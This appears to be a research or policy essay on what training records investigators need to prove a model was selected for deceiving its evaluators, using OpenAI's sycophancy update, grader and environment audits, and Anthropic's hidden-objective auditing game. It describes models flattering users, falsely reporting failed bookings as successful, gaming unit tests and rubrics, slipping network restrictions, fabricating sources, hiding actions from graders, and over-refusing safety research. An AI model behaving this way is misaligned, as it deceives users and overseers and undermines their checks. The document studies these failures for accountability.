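OpenAI did not give the weight of any signal, identify a reward-model version or release a training episode in either account. It also did not describe the primary signal or explain whether it had trained a reward model on the clicks or used them in some other way. It is unclear from the two accounts when OpenAI started using the clicks. In April it described user feedback of this kind as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models, and in May as an additional signal that the update had introduced. Both descriptions could be true if OpenAI had used the clicks earlier in a different form, but confirming this would require dated records.

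Outsiders therefore can't check OpenAI's explanation. Because the update combined several changes, the best test would be to repeat the training without the new signal and see how much sycophancy remained. OpenAI tests such changes separately before combining them, so it may already have models that would help answer this.

Lawyers have begun to use the first account as evidence. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) presents the phrase about "disingenuous" responses as an admission. The phrase would only partly support a finding about the model's selection history, because OpenAI did not specify which answers were false or whether users liked them because they were false. In June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for a coalition of 42 states, which want details about ChatGPT's sycophancy among other things (Harvey, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI,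 Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, 2026). Eight states sued in October, alleging that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in ways that encourage users to trust it (Geo News, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*, 2026). No court has yet found these allegations to be true.

### How a small difference in scores changes a model

A standard result shows why the missing details matter. Developers often train a model to earn high scores while penalising it for drifting from the model they started with. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) writes the goal as the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty keeps the model's language normal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that it also keeps the outputs similar to those used to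 train the reward model.

The model that does best on this goal has a known form, which *RLVF* (2024) gives as

p\*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt and y is one possible output. The starting model gives y the probability p₀(y | x), and the trained model gives it p\*(y | x). The score of y as an answer to x is r(y), and exp is the exponential function. β is the strength of the penalty, so a larger β means less change from the starting model. In the formula from Shapira and colleagues in the previous section, β instead multiplies the reward, so a larger β means more change. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1.

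The exponential comes from rearranging the goal. For a single prompt, the average reward minus the penalty equals β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence between the model in training and p\*. Z(x) does not depend on the model, and the divergence is zero if the model matches p\* and positive otherwise, so the goal is highest when the two match.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one misleading and one honest, and the starting model gives the misleading one 10% of the time. Z(x) cancels when one answer's probability is divided by the other's, so training multiplies the odds of the misleading answer by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is its score minus the honest answer's score. If β is 0.1 and a reward model scores the misleading answer 0.3 above the honest one, the odds rise about twentyfold and the trained model gives the misleading answer about 69% of the time. If another version of the reward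 model scores it 0.1 below the honest one, the trained model gives it only about 4% of the time. The usual accuracy tests might not distinguish the two versions, since Wu found that a modest share of wrong labels barely lowers a reward model's accuracy.

The same thing can happen when no reward model changes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer's primary signal scores the misleading answer 0.2 below the honest one, and a signal based on users' clicks scores it 0.5 above. If clicks make up 10% of the total score, the misleading answer ends up 0.13 behind and its share falls to 3%. If they make up 40%, it ends up 0.08 ahead and its share rises to 20%. The misleading answer moves ahead once clicks make up more than about 29% of the total. OpenAI's explanation would work this way in practice, so it is hard to assess without knowing how much weight each signal had.

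These percentages describe a theoretical optimum, and real training runs may stop short of it. PPO, a common training algorithm, only approximates it, as *From Approximation to Emergence* notes, and a developer may end a run early. The percentages also depend on the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.2, the answer that scored 0.3 higher would reach 33% instead of 69%. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several recent projects that improved results with no penalty at all. In that case the optimum is to give the highest-scoring answer every time, however small its lead, so the choice of reward-model version would matter even more.

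It is easier to predict whether a reward model will increase or reduce sycophancy than by how much. Shapira and colleagues took questions that included a user's false belief, and for each one generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on questions where the reward model favoured agreement and less common on the rest. An investigator with a saved reward model could run the same test years after training.

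### What a version record must hold

For the April update, an adjudicator would need at least the following records.

| Record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Each reward model's weights, or a hash of them | Whether a reward model handed over later is the one used in training |
| The labels that trained it, including users' clicks | Whether approval of false answers fed into the scores |
| Every signal in the mix, with its weight | How much influence the primary signal lost |
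| Dates or training steps for each version and mix | Which scores shaped GG and which shaped HH |
| Episodes, with each signal's score and the version that gave it | Whether misleading answers outscored honest answers to the same prompt |
| The penalty β and the starting checkpoint | How far the scores could have moved the model |

A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different string. A hash can prove that a reward model's file is genuine, but scoring answers requires the model's weights, so the developer or an independent custodian has to keep those as well. At two bytes per weight, a reward model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

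The episodes need scores for several outputs to the same prompt, because a single score shows little about which outputs the reward model prefers. As Shapira and colleagues point out, adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores leaves its preferences unchanged. A score of 0.8 from one version could therefore be a less favorable rating than 0.5 from another.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how much a developer can learn from such records. It concerns a harmless habit of OpenAI's models, which kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. The "Nerdy" personality, an optional style, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of those mentions. Researchers compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that did not, and found that the reward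 signal for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to those with the words in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. They also tracked the words over the course of training and found that their use was growing outside the Nerdy style at nearly the same relative rate as within it.

This audit is close to the inquiry that a finding about a model's selection history would require, except that the behavior it traced, using words like "goblin", doesn't mislead anyone. OpenAI could do the audit because it still had the training outputs and could tell how each reward signal scored them. The company published only summary figures, so outsiders can't check the result. The audit also shows that dates matter, because GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and its training examples contained many of the creature words.

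### Training on users' reactions

Researchers at Meta have published the kind of detail that OpenAI left out. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which responses from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart emoji, which users give to about 0.1% of messages. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, keeping the weight on helpfulness at 0.7 and on safety at 0.3, and compared them using at least a million prompts from real users for each version.

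| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The smaller gain in hearts is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 19%. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, because users often give hearts at the end of a conversation. These repeated goodbyes are reward hacking, but they do not give users a false impression. Han and colleagues also found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones. A signal that does not depend on truth does not inherently favour falsehood, but it will favour false answers wherever they are more cheerful than true ones.

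A simulation published five months before the GPT-4o update gives clearer evidence of deception. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion weights on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by another language model. In one task, the model tried to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

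In another task, users asked for advice about harmful urges. Even when only 2% of users would reward encouragement, the model learned to identify those users from hints about their character and encourage their urges, while advising everyone else properly. This model scored no differently from the original on standard sycophancy tests. The researchers also used an AI judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task this stopped the lies, but the model began to talk users out of booking.

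No real users took part, and the researchers chose tasks in which they expected trouble, so the study does not show how common such behaviour is in commercial products. Williams and colleagues note that tests on prompts not used in training may miss behaviour that appears only with certain users, and that only the developer can test the model on its training prompts. An outside investigator would therefore need the developer to keep those prompts and share them.

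Real users may reward similar behaviour. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual when a conversation had moderate or severe potential to disempower them. In tests on artificial prompts, a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred responses with that potential.

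### When flattery counts as deception

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting "quirks in the human evaluators to look preferable" without improving their answers. This description covers much more than deception. According to OpenAI, the April model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. If a user complains about a sister and clicks thumbs-up because the chatbot takes the user's side, the answer may be bad for the user but contain nothing false. Such an answer would not meet the first element of a selection-history finding, that the output was misleading.

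Praise is harder to classify. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give the example of a user who jokingly proposed opening a cafe that would serve soggy cereal. The chatbot answered that the plan had potential. Even if independent experts judged that to be false, it did not mislead the user, who was joking. If the user had clicked thumbs-up out of amusement, the score would not meet the second element, that the evaluator scored the output higher because it was misleading. But if someone sincerely asked whether to put their savings into such a cafe, and clicked thumbs-up because they believed market research that the chatbot had invented in its favour, the answer would satisfy both elements. The false report of a successful booking in the simulation by Williams and colleagues also satisfies both.

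Agreeing with a user's existing mistake is an intermediate case. A person who wrongly thinks a medicine is safe with alcohol might ask the chatbot to confirm it, and feel relieved when it does. The chatbot did not create the false belief, but its answer would satisfy the first element because Artiga and Paternotte's definition also covers keeping information from someone. The answer would also satisfy the second element if the person would have scored it lower on learning the truth, though someone who only wanted reassurance might not have.

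A thumbs-up doesn't show why the user gave it. As with the coding assistant, an investigator could give comparable people the correct facts and have them score the conversations again. If knowing the facts didn't change the scores, that would suggest that users had liked the warmth of the answers rather than their factual claims.

The users who click are also rating answers from an earlier version of the chatbot. If the developer trains a reward model on those clicks, the reward model scores the new answers in training, which no user has seen. An adjudicator would have to show that false answers had misled users into clicking, that the clicks had trained the reward model to favour such answers, and that its scores had made them more common. If the developer kept the clicks but overwrote the reward model, the adjudicator might prove that the old chatbot had misled its users and that the new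 one misled them more often, but could not show that the clicks had caused the increase.

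## Environment and grader code: tasks whose tests could be cheated

Rater labels, and the reward models trained on them, are based on people's opinions of a model's outputs, but most scores in post-training now come from test programs and grader models. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that programs can check answers in mathematics and coding, while many open-ended tasks rely on a rubric. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, and a grader model decides which of them an output meets. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company General Reasoning trained a model on tasks drawn from a pool of 2.2 million across 147 environments. People could not score work on this scale. GLM-5.2, another company's language model, graded the tasks that had rubrics.

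A grader's score depends on its code, its prompt and the inputs it runs on, so the same output can earn a different score if any of these changes.

### The same answers, graded twice

*OPD Before RL* (2026) tested a suspicion that a model trained against a rubric was earning points by claiming its answers were correct. A grader model rescored the same answers with a new prompt, which told it not to give credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. The score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

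This is the automated version of showing the command logs to the coding assistant's raters and asking them to score again. It is much faster, since a developer can regrade thousands of answers overnight. But the new prompt was also stricter in general, so some of the drop in scores may be unrelated to false claims. An adjudicator would want to know how much the same prompt lowers the scores of answers that make no claims about themselves.

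*AdvancedIF* (2025) describes a similar problem in training a model to follow instructions. The model earned a reward only if the grader judged that it had met every criterion, and it began adding statements such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the grater into giving high rewards. The researchers then added two criteria to every task, one of which required the response to be free of oddities such as long self-evaluations, and this solved the problem in their experiments. A response with such a statement could therefore earn full reward before the change and none after it. Someone reading a log of the two scores could not explain the difference without knowing which version of the rubric was used for each.

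Which part of training the logs cover also matters. At one stage in *OPD Before RL*, in 41% of cases, all eight answers to the same prompt earned full marks from the rubric. A score equal to the average does not change the weights under the update formula. If all eight answers contained the same false claim, the rubric scores from that stage would therefore show no selection for it. The evidence would be in earlier episodes, when only some of the answers made the claim and those answers scored higher.

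### Two cheats that spread through OpenAI's training

Reward hacking can spread quickly because many environments may share the same weakness. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an example from the training of a model in the same class as o1 and o3-mini. In each task, the model was given a partly written program and told to make all the unit tests pass. During training, it found two ways to pass without doing the work, both of which affected nearly all the environments. Staff noticed each one only after it had spread. They then fixed the bugs that allowed it, and the rate of cheating fell sharply.

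OpenAI detected the cheating by using GPT-4o to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and final output. A second monitor given only the actions caught much less. An investigator with records of the submitted code but not the reasoning might therefore miss many of these episodes.

Cheating became more common while the graders' code rewarded it and rare once the code stopped doing so, which is good evidence that the scores caused it. To use this evidence, an adjudicator would have to match each episode to the version of the code that scored it. Programmers identify a saved version by its commit, a short string that changes whenever the code does. A log entry such as "task 214, passed" could describe honest work or a cheat, but with the commit an investigator can run the old grader and the repaired one on the same submission. OpenAI's post gives neither the commits nor the number of cheating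 episodes that training rewarded.

### Regular audits of 147 environments

General Reasoning checked its environments before training and then kept auditing them while the model trained. In each round, the auditors extracted one record per session (an attempt at a task) from the training logs. It contained every result the environment had returned, with its reward, every error, and the reason the session ended. Zarov and colleagues describe four kinds of check:

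- The auditors looked for results that should be impossible, such as a session with two final scores.
- They measured how many sessions each environment lost to technical faults.
- They searched the agents' commands and the environments' replies for signs that an agent had reached answers or scoring files.
- They looked for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score. They also took the three best sessions in each environment, rebuilt the submitted work from the history of edits, and checked what it actually did.

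Rounds took place every one to three days, and each covered between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. The auditors confirmed each finding in the raw event logs before acting on it. By the end of the run, the company had made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories. The most common faults related to scoring are listed below, and some environments had several.

| Fault | Environments fixed |
|---|---|
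| The environment revealed the correct answer or part of the scoring | 60 |
| The grader marked work wrongly, or nobody could complete the task | 34 |
| A fixed or trivial answer earned much of the score | 16 |
| An agent had an existing tool do work it was supposed to program itself | 15 |
| An agent could recover the solution from the task's surroundings | 14 |
| The grader model failed, for example by giving no verdict | 11 |

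Many types of fault first showed up in the model's behaviour rather than in code reviews, so an adjudicator shouldn't treat a clean code review as proof that the scores were sound. Blocking one way of cheating sometimes led agents to find another, so a single fix does not show that cheating stopped.

The second row shows that undeserved scores don't always come from cheating. Where a grader compared honest work with the wrong answer, training may have discouraged good behaviour even though nobody misled anyone. Technical failures can have a similar effect, according to Zarov and colleagues. A developer can discard a session that crashed, but if the environment reports the crash as a score of zero, the model is trained as though it had failed the task. Fixing these problems also caused new ones, and in some environments the added checks blocked honest work.

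A single training run included 305 fixes to 114 repositories, an average of more than two each. An adjudicator therefore could not tell from a repository's name alone which rules applied to a given session.

### What Anthropic's monitoring missed

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes the checks on the training of Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to a limited group of customers in April. Before training, Anthropic reviewed the environments for possible reward hacks and for tasks whose instructions did not match their scoring. The review found many faults, which staff fixed, but it missed others, and Anthropic trained the model on some faulty environments. Anthropic has not measured how effective the review was.

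Anthropic also monitored episodes during training. To test this system, it ran one key component on a set of realistic reward hacks. The component flagged about 90% of them often enough that Anthropic would have treated them as a severe problem in a real run. That figure is a share of the hacks that Anthropic chose for the test, so it does not mean that the monitoring catches 90% of all cheating. The hacks it missed or did not catch reliably were of four types:

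- an attempt to use a tool in an unsupported way, which the monitor took for inefficiency;
- doing only the part of a task that the grader would check, or looking for easy points;
- a hack that the prompt had described as permissible, which Anthropic does in some environments to keep cheating from leading to wider misbehaviour;
- a wrong answer stated so confidently that a grader model accepted it.

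A confident wrong answer that the grader accepts comes closest to deceiving an evaluator. An agent that does only the graded part of a task exploits a gap in what the designers chose to check, and its score for that part may be correct. But a grader that accepts a wrong answer has misjudged what the designers wanted it to assess. The answer is misleading and the score depends on the false impression, so this case appears to meet the first two elements of a selection-history finding.

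An investigator could test whether a wrong answer's confident tone misled the grader by having the grader score the answer twice more, once with the correct solution in view and once with the answer reworded to sound hesitant. If both scores were lower than the original, the grader had missed the error the first time, and the confident tone had helped raise the score. Such answers may also be hard for monitors to catch, because the episode contains no forbidden action and a monitor that is itself a language model may be misled in the same way.

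*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* offers a way to tell a misled grader from a badly written rubric. The study compared the grader used in training with a panel of three stronger models from different families. Where the training grader gave credit for a criterion and the panel did not, the grader had failed. In other cases, even strong graders using the rubric preferred the trained model's responses, while judges without it preferred the original model's, because the rubric had left out something important. Better graders reduced grader failures without eliminating them, but could not fix omissions in the rubric. Only grader failures would support a finding that the model had been rewarded for misleading its evaluator.

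In the system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic describes an automated review of several hundred thousand training transcripts. In about 0.01% of episodes, the model got around network restrictions and downloaded data that let it take a shortcut. In at least a few episodes, it invented missing input data or cited sources it had not consulted. These fabrications are closer to deception than the downloads, but they would support a finding that the model was selected for deception only if graders had rewarded them, so an investigator would need each episode's score as well as its transcript.

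Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity. In a small number of episodes, it found signs that the model was considering how a grader would score its work, and in one case how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions. None of this appeared in the model's written reasoning. Such evidence would matter a great deal under Thormann's definition, which depends on what a system represents internally, but it isn't required to show that a model was selected for deceiving its evaluators.

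In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that some high-risk training environments were still paused until staff could review them by hand.

### Whether a program can be deceived

Much of the cheating in these cases got past test programs. These programs have no beliefs, so they cannot be deceived in the ordinary sense of the word.

The definition of deception that Kenton and colleagues adapted from animal signalling does not mention beliefs, so code that passes its tests but doesn't work seems to fit it.

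Whether a cheated test counts as deceiving the evaluators depends on what the designers meant the score to indicate. In one of General Reasoning's environments, agents had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One agent's submission looked up stored results and scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. The designers meant a high score to indicate a working compiler, so the signal was false. If an agent instead copies a correct answer that the environment has revealed by mistake, the score is misleading only if the designers meant it to show that the model could work the answer out. A program that gives the same answer to every test and still earns most of the points is harder to classify. It earns each point under the rules, as in the boat-racing game, but the designers presumably meant the total to show how well the program worked.

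NIST, the US standards agency, similarly judges cheating in AI model evaluations by whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, not by whether the model understood that it was breaking the rules. For an adjudicator to apply this test, the developer should record before training what each score is supposed to show. Otherwise, the developer could choose the most convenient account of its intentions after a complaint.

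A good reason to count programs as evaluators is that a developer could otherwise escape the rule by replacing people and grader models with tests, even if the tests were easier to fool. But including programs would make the rule very broad. Sixty of General Reasoning's environments revealed answers, and the company looked harder for such flaws than most are likely to. Learning to beat a test program is also different from learning what convinces a person, although Zarov and colleagues cite evidence that cheating learned in coding environments can lead to sabotage elsewhere.

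The idea of deception fits grader models better than it fits test programs. It is debatable whether grader models have beliefs, but they respond to the meaning of what they read. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy, self-praise and excessive length among the features that can raise their scores, whereas models cheat test programs mainly by gaming explicit rules. Flattery and self-praise work on people too. An adjudicator could reasonably treat misleading a grader model like misleading a person, and make a separate finding, with its own consequences, when a model has learned to cheat a test program.

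### A record for every score

Both findings would need much the same evidence. If the developer of the hypothetical coding assistant replaced its raters with a grader model, the record of one episode might contain the following.

| Record | Example | Use to an adjudicator |
|---|---|---|
| Code commit | Bug-fixing task 214, commit 7c1e | Running the environment and grader as they were |
| Grader model and prompt | The grader's exact version, and prompt 12 | Grading again with the same or corrected instructions |
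| Inputs visible to the grader | Final code and closing message, but no command log | Deciding whether the grader could have noticed a false report |
| Score and the grader's reply | 8 out of 10, "the tests pass" | Finding what earned the score |
| Reward version | Version 5, the score minus a penalty for length | Calculating what reached the weights |

The last row is necessary because the grader's score is often only part of the reward. For example, General Reasoning subtracted points for badly formed commands and left some sessions out of training. Storing the grader's reply is especially important if the grader belongs to another company, because that company may withdraw the grader. The developer could then not repeat the grading, and the stored reply would be the best evidence of why the output scored well.

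Developers should record the inputs the grader received, because they may differ from what the design specified. Anthropic found that a technical error had let scoring code in some environments see the model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes before its answer. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post about such errors, suggests auditing 100 random samples of the exact input. If a fault affects 5% of episodes, a sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one affected episode. If it affects 0.01%, the chance is only about 1%, so rare faults require the kind of automated search that General Reasoning used.

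*Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team, 2026) describes a system that comes close to producing such a record. The team used it to train Occamy-1.0, a model for office work. It ties each episode to the version of the environment, the checkpoint, the grader and the limits on time and computing. Hashes identify the contents of each task, including its instructions, starting files, tools and grader. The reward has a name and a version, which keeps the official score distinct from one that gives partial credit.

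To protect the evidence, the team fixes the grading rules before the model attempts a task, and the system seals the record of the attempt before the grader scores it. If someone later corrects a task, the corrected version gets a new identifier and the old version stays unchanged. Technical failures are never scored as zero. When a task involves changing data in an outside service, the system compares the service's log with the log of the agent's commands. Every change must appear in both, so an agent or employee would have to alter both logs to hide one.

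Accio Team audited 4,352 episodes and confirmed four cases of reward hacking, all from the same task. It counted a case only when it could connect a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation, and marked cases with missing evidence as unknown. The team concluded that faulty tasks were the cause, not strategic deception by the model. But faulty tasks can still select for deception. Some required the model to interpret images without a working tool, and the grader sometimes rewarded plausible made-up answers. If those answers scored higher than honest reports of failure, the first two elements of a finding would be present, whatever the model's strategy. Accio Team has released the model's weights and some of its training data, but the sealed lists of versions and counts remain internal, so outsiders cannot yet use them to check whether made-up answers scored higher.

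Developers can keep records on a large scale. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 481 million stored transcripts, some of them from training environments, after its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four incidents.

### Environments from outside vendors

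Developers buy some of their environments from other companies. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that Chinese AI developers are buying about $500 million worth of data, including environments, from American companies such as Mercor, Surge AI, AfterQuery and Turing. A developer that wants its model to make better slides might buy a copy of PowerPoint for the model to practise on, along with a rubric for grading the results. The vendor may hire consultants and designers to write the rubric.

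When a developer buys a task from a vendor, the developer has the finished rubric, but the vendor may have the earlier drafts, the experts' instructions and any complaints that the grader was easy to fool. These records would help an adjudicator establish what the designers meant the score to measure, and could reveal whether anyone knew of a weakness before training began. If the vendor is in another country, the adjudicator may have no power to demand these records.

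Free environments have similar problems. General Reasoning used many open-source environments and found faults in nearly all of them, including revealed answers, incomplete instructions and missing solutions. One collection lacked the solution programs that 982 of its tasks needed. A developer can at least save a copy of an open environment and its public change history. The vendor of a purchased environment may send only occasional updates, without explaining what changed.

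A fault in an outsider's work can go unnoticed, as it did in Anthropic's security incidents. All four happened in evaluations built by the same partner. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The incidents occurred in tests rather than training, but a purchased training environment could also behave differently from its description. A developer that relied on the vendor's description would have an inaccurate record of the conditions under which its model earned its scores.

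A contract could require the vendor to supply the full code, the grader's prompt and a history of changes, and to keep its drafts and test results for a fixed period. If the vendor sold the same environment to several developers, its records would also show which of them had received the faulty version. An adjudicator who found that one model had learned to deceive its grader in that environment would then know which other models to examine.

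## Data provenance: an audit of a model trained with a hidden objective

Scores explain only part of a model's behaviour. Models also learn from documents, example answers and other models' outputs, which a rater or grader may never have seen. Data provenance is the record of where this data came from, who or what made it, and how it was changed before training.

A 2025 exercise at Anthropic tested how much access to training data helps an investigator. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and had four teams look for it. They define a model as having an objective if its behavior is consistent with pursuing that objective in many settings, including ones absent from its training. The objective is hidden if the model generally does not disclose it when asked. This model's objective was to do whatever reward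 models rate highly, even where users would not want it.

### How the researchers trained the model

Marks and colleagues started with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a finished Anthropic model, and invented 52 errors that reward models might make. The invented errors included giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate and lower scores to health advice that told people to see a doctor. The training had three stages.

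1. Another Claude model wrote 522,670 documents, such as memos and paper abstracts, about a fictional Oxford study that had discovered the errors. The researchers trained the model on these. In a multiple-choice test about the study, it then gave the correct answers an average probability of 90%, up from 42%.
2. The researchers told the model to maximise its reward-model score and let it plan its answers in a hidden scratchpad. They deleted the instruction and the scratchpad, then trained the model on about 74,000 of the remaining question-and-answer pairs. These exploited 47 of the errors. A classifier removed conversations in which any of the other five could have applied.
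3. In training with rewards, a program gave points for exploiting the 47 errors and a large penalty for mentioning flaws in reward models. A quarter of the prompts tried to make the model reveal its objective. On similar prompts held back for testing, the share of responses that discussed the errors fell from 39% to 3%.

The last stage rewarded the model for hiding the reasons for its behaviour from users. But the model misled no evaluator, because the researchers had written the scoring program to penalise disclosure. A finding that the model was selected for deceiving its evaluators would therefore fail. The same finding about the coding assistant would fail if its raters had seen the command logs and still approved the false reports.

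### What the four teams found

The teams knew nothing about the objective. They had about a day to look for anything concerning, then up to two days to explain the model's odd habit of ending poems with extra verses about the poems themselves. The habit was one of the five errors held out of the later training. To succeed, a team had to trace it to the model's knowledge of reward-model errors and identify more than 90% of those errors.

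Teams 1, 2 and 3 received the model's weights and three sets of data: 4.5 million sequences of pretraining text, about 70,000 example answers, and about 10,000 episodes from training with rewards. One in 10,000 pretraining sequences came from the invented documents. Team 4, whose members came from outside Anthropic, could only prompt the model.

| Team | Access | Method | Hours worked | Researcher-hours | Result |
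|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | Inspected internal features active on a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours | 1.5 | 1.5 | Found the objective |
| 2 | Weights and data | Catalogued odd behaviours, wrote the openings of the model's replies, and inspected related features | 11 | 31 | Found the objective |
| 3 | Weights and data, but no feature tools | Wrote the openings of replies, then searched the data | 6 | 10 | Found the objective |
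| 4 | Prompts only | Questioned the model | More than 14 | More than 70 | Did not find it |

For the successful teams, the hours count the time until they found the invented documents. The features came from sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret by reading the training text on which each part is most active. Teams 1 and 2 used this method to get from the model's internals to the documents. Team 3 began the model's replies with a line about what it should remember not to mention, and some of the continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search for those terms when a search for an invented name, Carlos Mendoza, found one of the documents.

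The data seem to have mattered more than the weights. Team 3 had the weights but in practice only prompted the model. Marks and colleagues later ran a simple search by meaning, with Team 1's sentence as the query, and it returned one of the documents in 20th place without using the audited model. Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It could not rule out, by talking to the model, that Anthropic had trained the model directly to show each one. That is a question about selection history, and the training data would often have settled it.

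### How far the result supports a duty to disclose data

The comparison is weak as an experiment. It involved one model and four teams of different sizes and backgrounds. Teams 1 and 2 began as a single team, which the researchers split after one member found the documents in 90 minutes. A colleague with the same access as those two teams had tried an earlier version of the exercise and failed after nine hours. The data were also not strictly necessary, since the model would describe the errors if someone asked about the Oxford study by name.

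The exercise also made the training data unusually useful, because the invented documents described the errors outright and were next to each other in the corpus. Marks and colleagues think that keyword searches are unlikely to work on real pretraining data, and that a real model's objective may never appear in its training text.

The result therefore modestly supports letting an investigator search the data itself. A public summary of training data, which some laws require, would probably omit a source that made up 0.01% of the text. Even the data the three teams received would not have been enough to establish what the model was selected for. The 10,000 episodes were the highest-scoring quarter, and the researchers had left out the attempts to make the model reveal its objective. An adjudicator would need the low-scoring episodes to see what the scores had discouraged, and would need the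 omitted episodes because the model learned concealment in them.

A provenance record would have made the search much shorter. The teams had only a one-sentence description of the training. A list of sources would have shown half a million documents that a Claude model had been prompted to write. It would also have shown that the example answers were written under an instruction to maximise the reward-model score, which the researchers later deleted. Without that instruction, the pairs look like ordinary conversations in which the assistant has some odd habits. The researchers had accidentally left scratchpad markers in 44 of the pairs, and Team 2 used them in its investigation.

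### Behaviour that no score rewarded

Marks and colleagues measured how often the model exploited each error when it had the chance.

| Stage | The 47 errors used in later training | The 5 held-out errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After the example answers | 33% | 34% |
| After training with rewards | 37% | 45% |

The rates start above zero because any model sometimes shows these behaviours, such as putting chocolate in a recipe. The held-out behaviours became more common even though the researchers had not set out to reward them. When the researchers repeated the training without the invented documents, the rate of held-out behaviours reached only 20%. The full model also exploited new errors that were first described to it in a news article in its prompt.

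The trained and held-out errors were not perfectly separated. The classifier missed a few example answers that exploited held-out errors. A run that skipped the example answers still showed the effect, but in that run an answer that earned points for a trained error could also exploit a held-out one.

An adjudicator who searched the records for scores given to extra verses in poems would find little or nothing, even though the habit came from training. If a finding covered only directly rewarded behaviour, a developer would escape it whenever a rewarded deception led to a slightly different one. Covering everything that training influenced would be too broad, because that includes everything the model does. A workable middle course would be to test whether the disputed behaviour largely disappears when someone repeats the training without the suspected cause. The researchers ran this kind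 of test when they repeated the training without the documents, which they could do because they still had the starting model and the data for each stage.

### Misalignment that post-training data may not show

Anthropic's 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview sorts misalignment (roughly, behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions) by whether post-training data would show signs of it.

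| Kind | How it arises | Detectable in post-training data |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Training encourages a misbehaviour, and the model repeats it in similar situations | Yes |
| Emergent | Training encourages one misbehaviour, and the model develops a different and possibly worse one | Yes |
| Pretraining | The model learns a misbehaviour from pretraining text, and post-training does not suppress it enough | No |
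| Proxy | Each example looks harmless, but the set is biased or unbalanced and the model generalises badly | No |
| Deceptive alignment | The model hides its reasoning and deliberately produces harmless-looking data | No |

A selection-history finding ordinarily involves direct misalignment, where training rewarded the disputed behaviour itself. With emergent misalignment, the records would show that training rewarded a different misbehaviour, and someone would still have to connect it to the disputed one. Anthropic believes that its models' attempts at blackmail when acting as agents came from pretraining, and that post-training failed to remove the behaviour. Failing to remove a behaviour is different from rewarding it, so a selection-history finding would fail in that case.

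Proxy misalignment is harder to see but may still be traceable. Anthropic's models had been refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. Staff traced the refusals to an imbalance between existing datasets and showed that certain stylistic features of prompts were causing them. A record of how much of each kind of data went into training could help auditors find a fault like this, which no single example would have revealed.

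The selection-history test misses deceptive alignment. If a model behaved well in training only to avoid correction, its outputs would be good and evaluators would score them accurately, even while misjudging the model. The records would therefore show no output that scored well by misleading the evaluators. Thormann's definition, which is based on what a system represents internally, suits this case better. Anthropic thinks that at current levels of ability most, though not all, misaligned patterns of behaviour would leave some sign in training.

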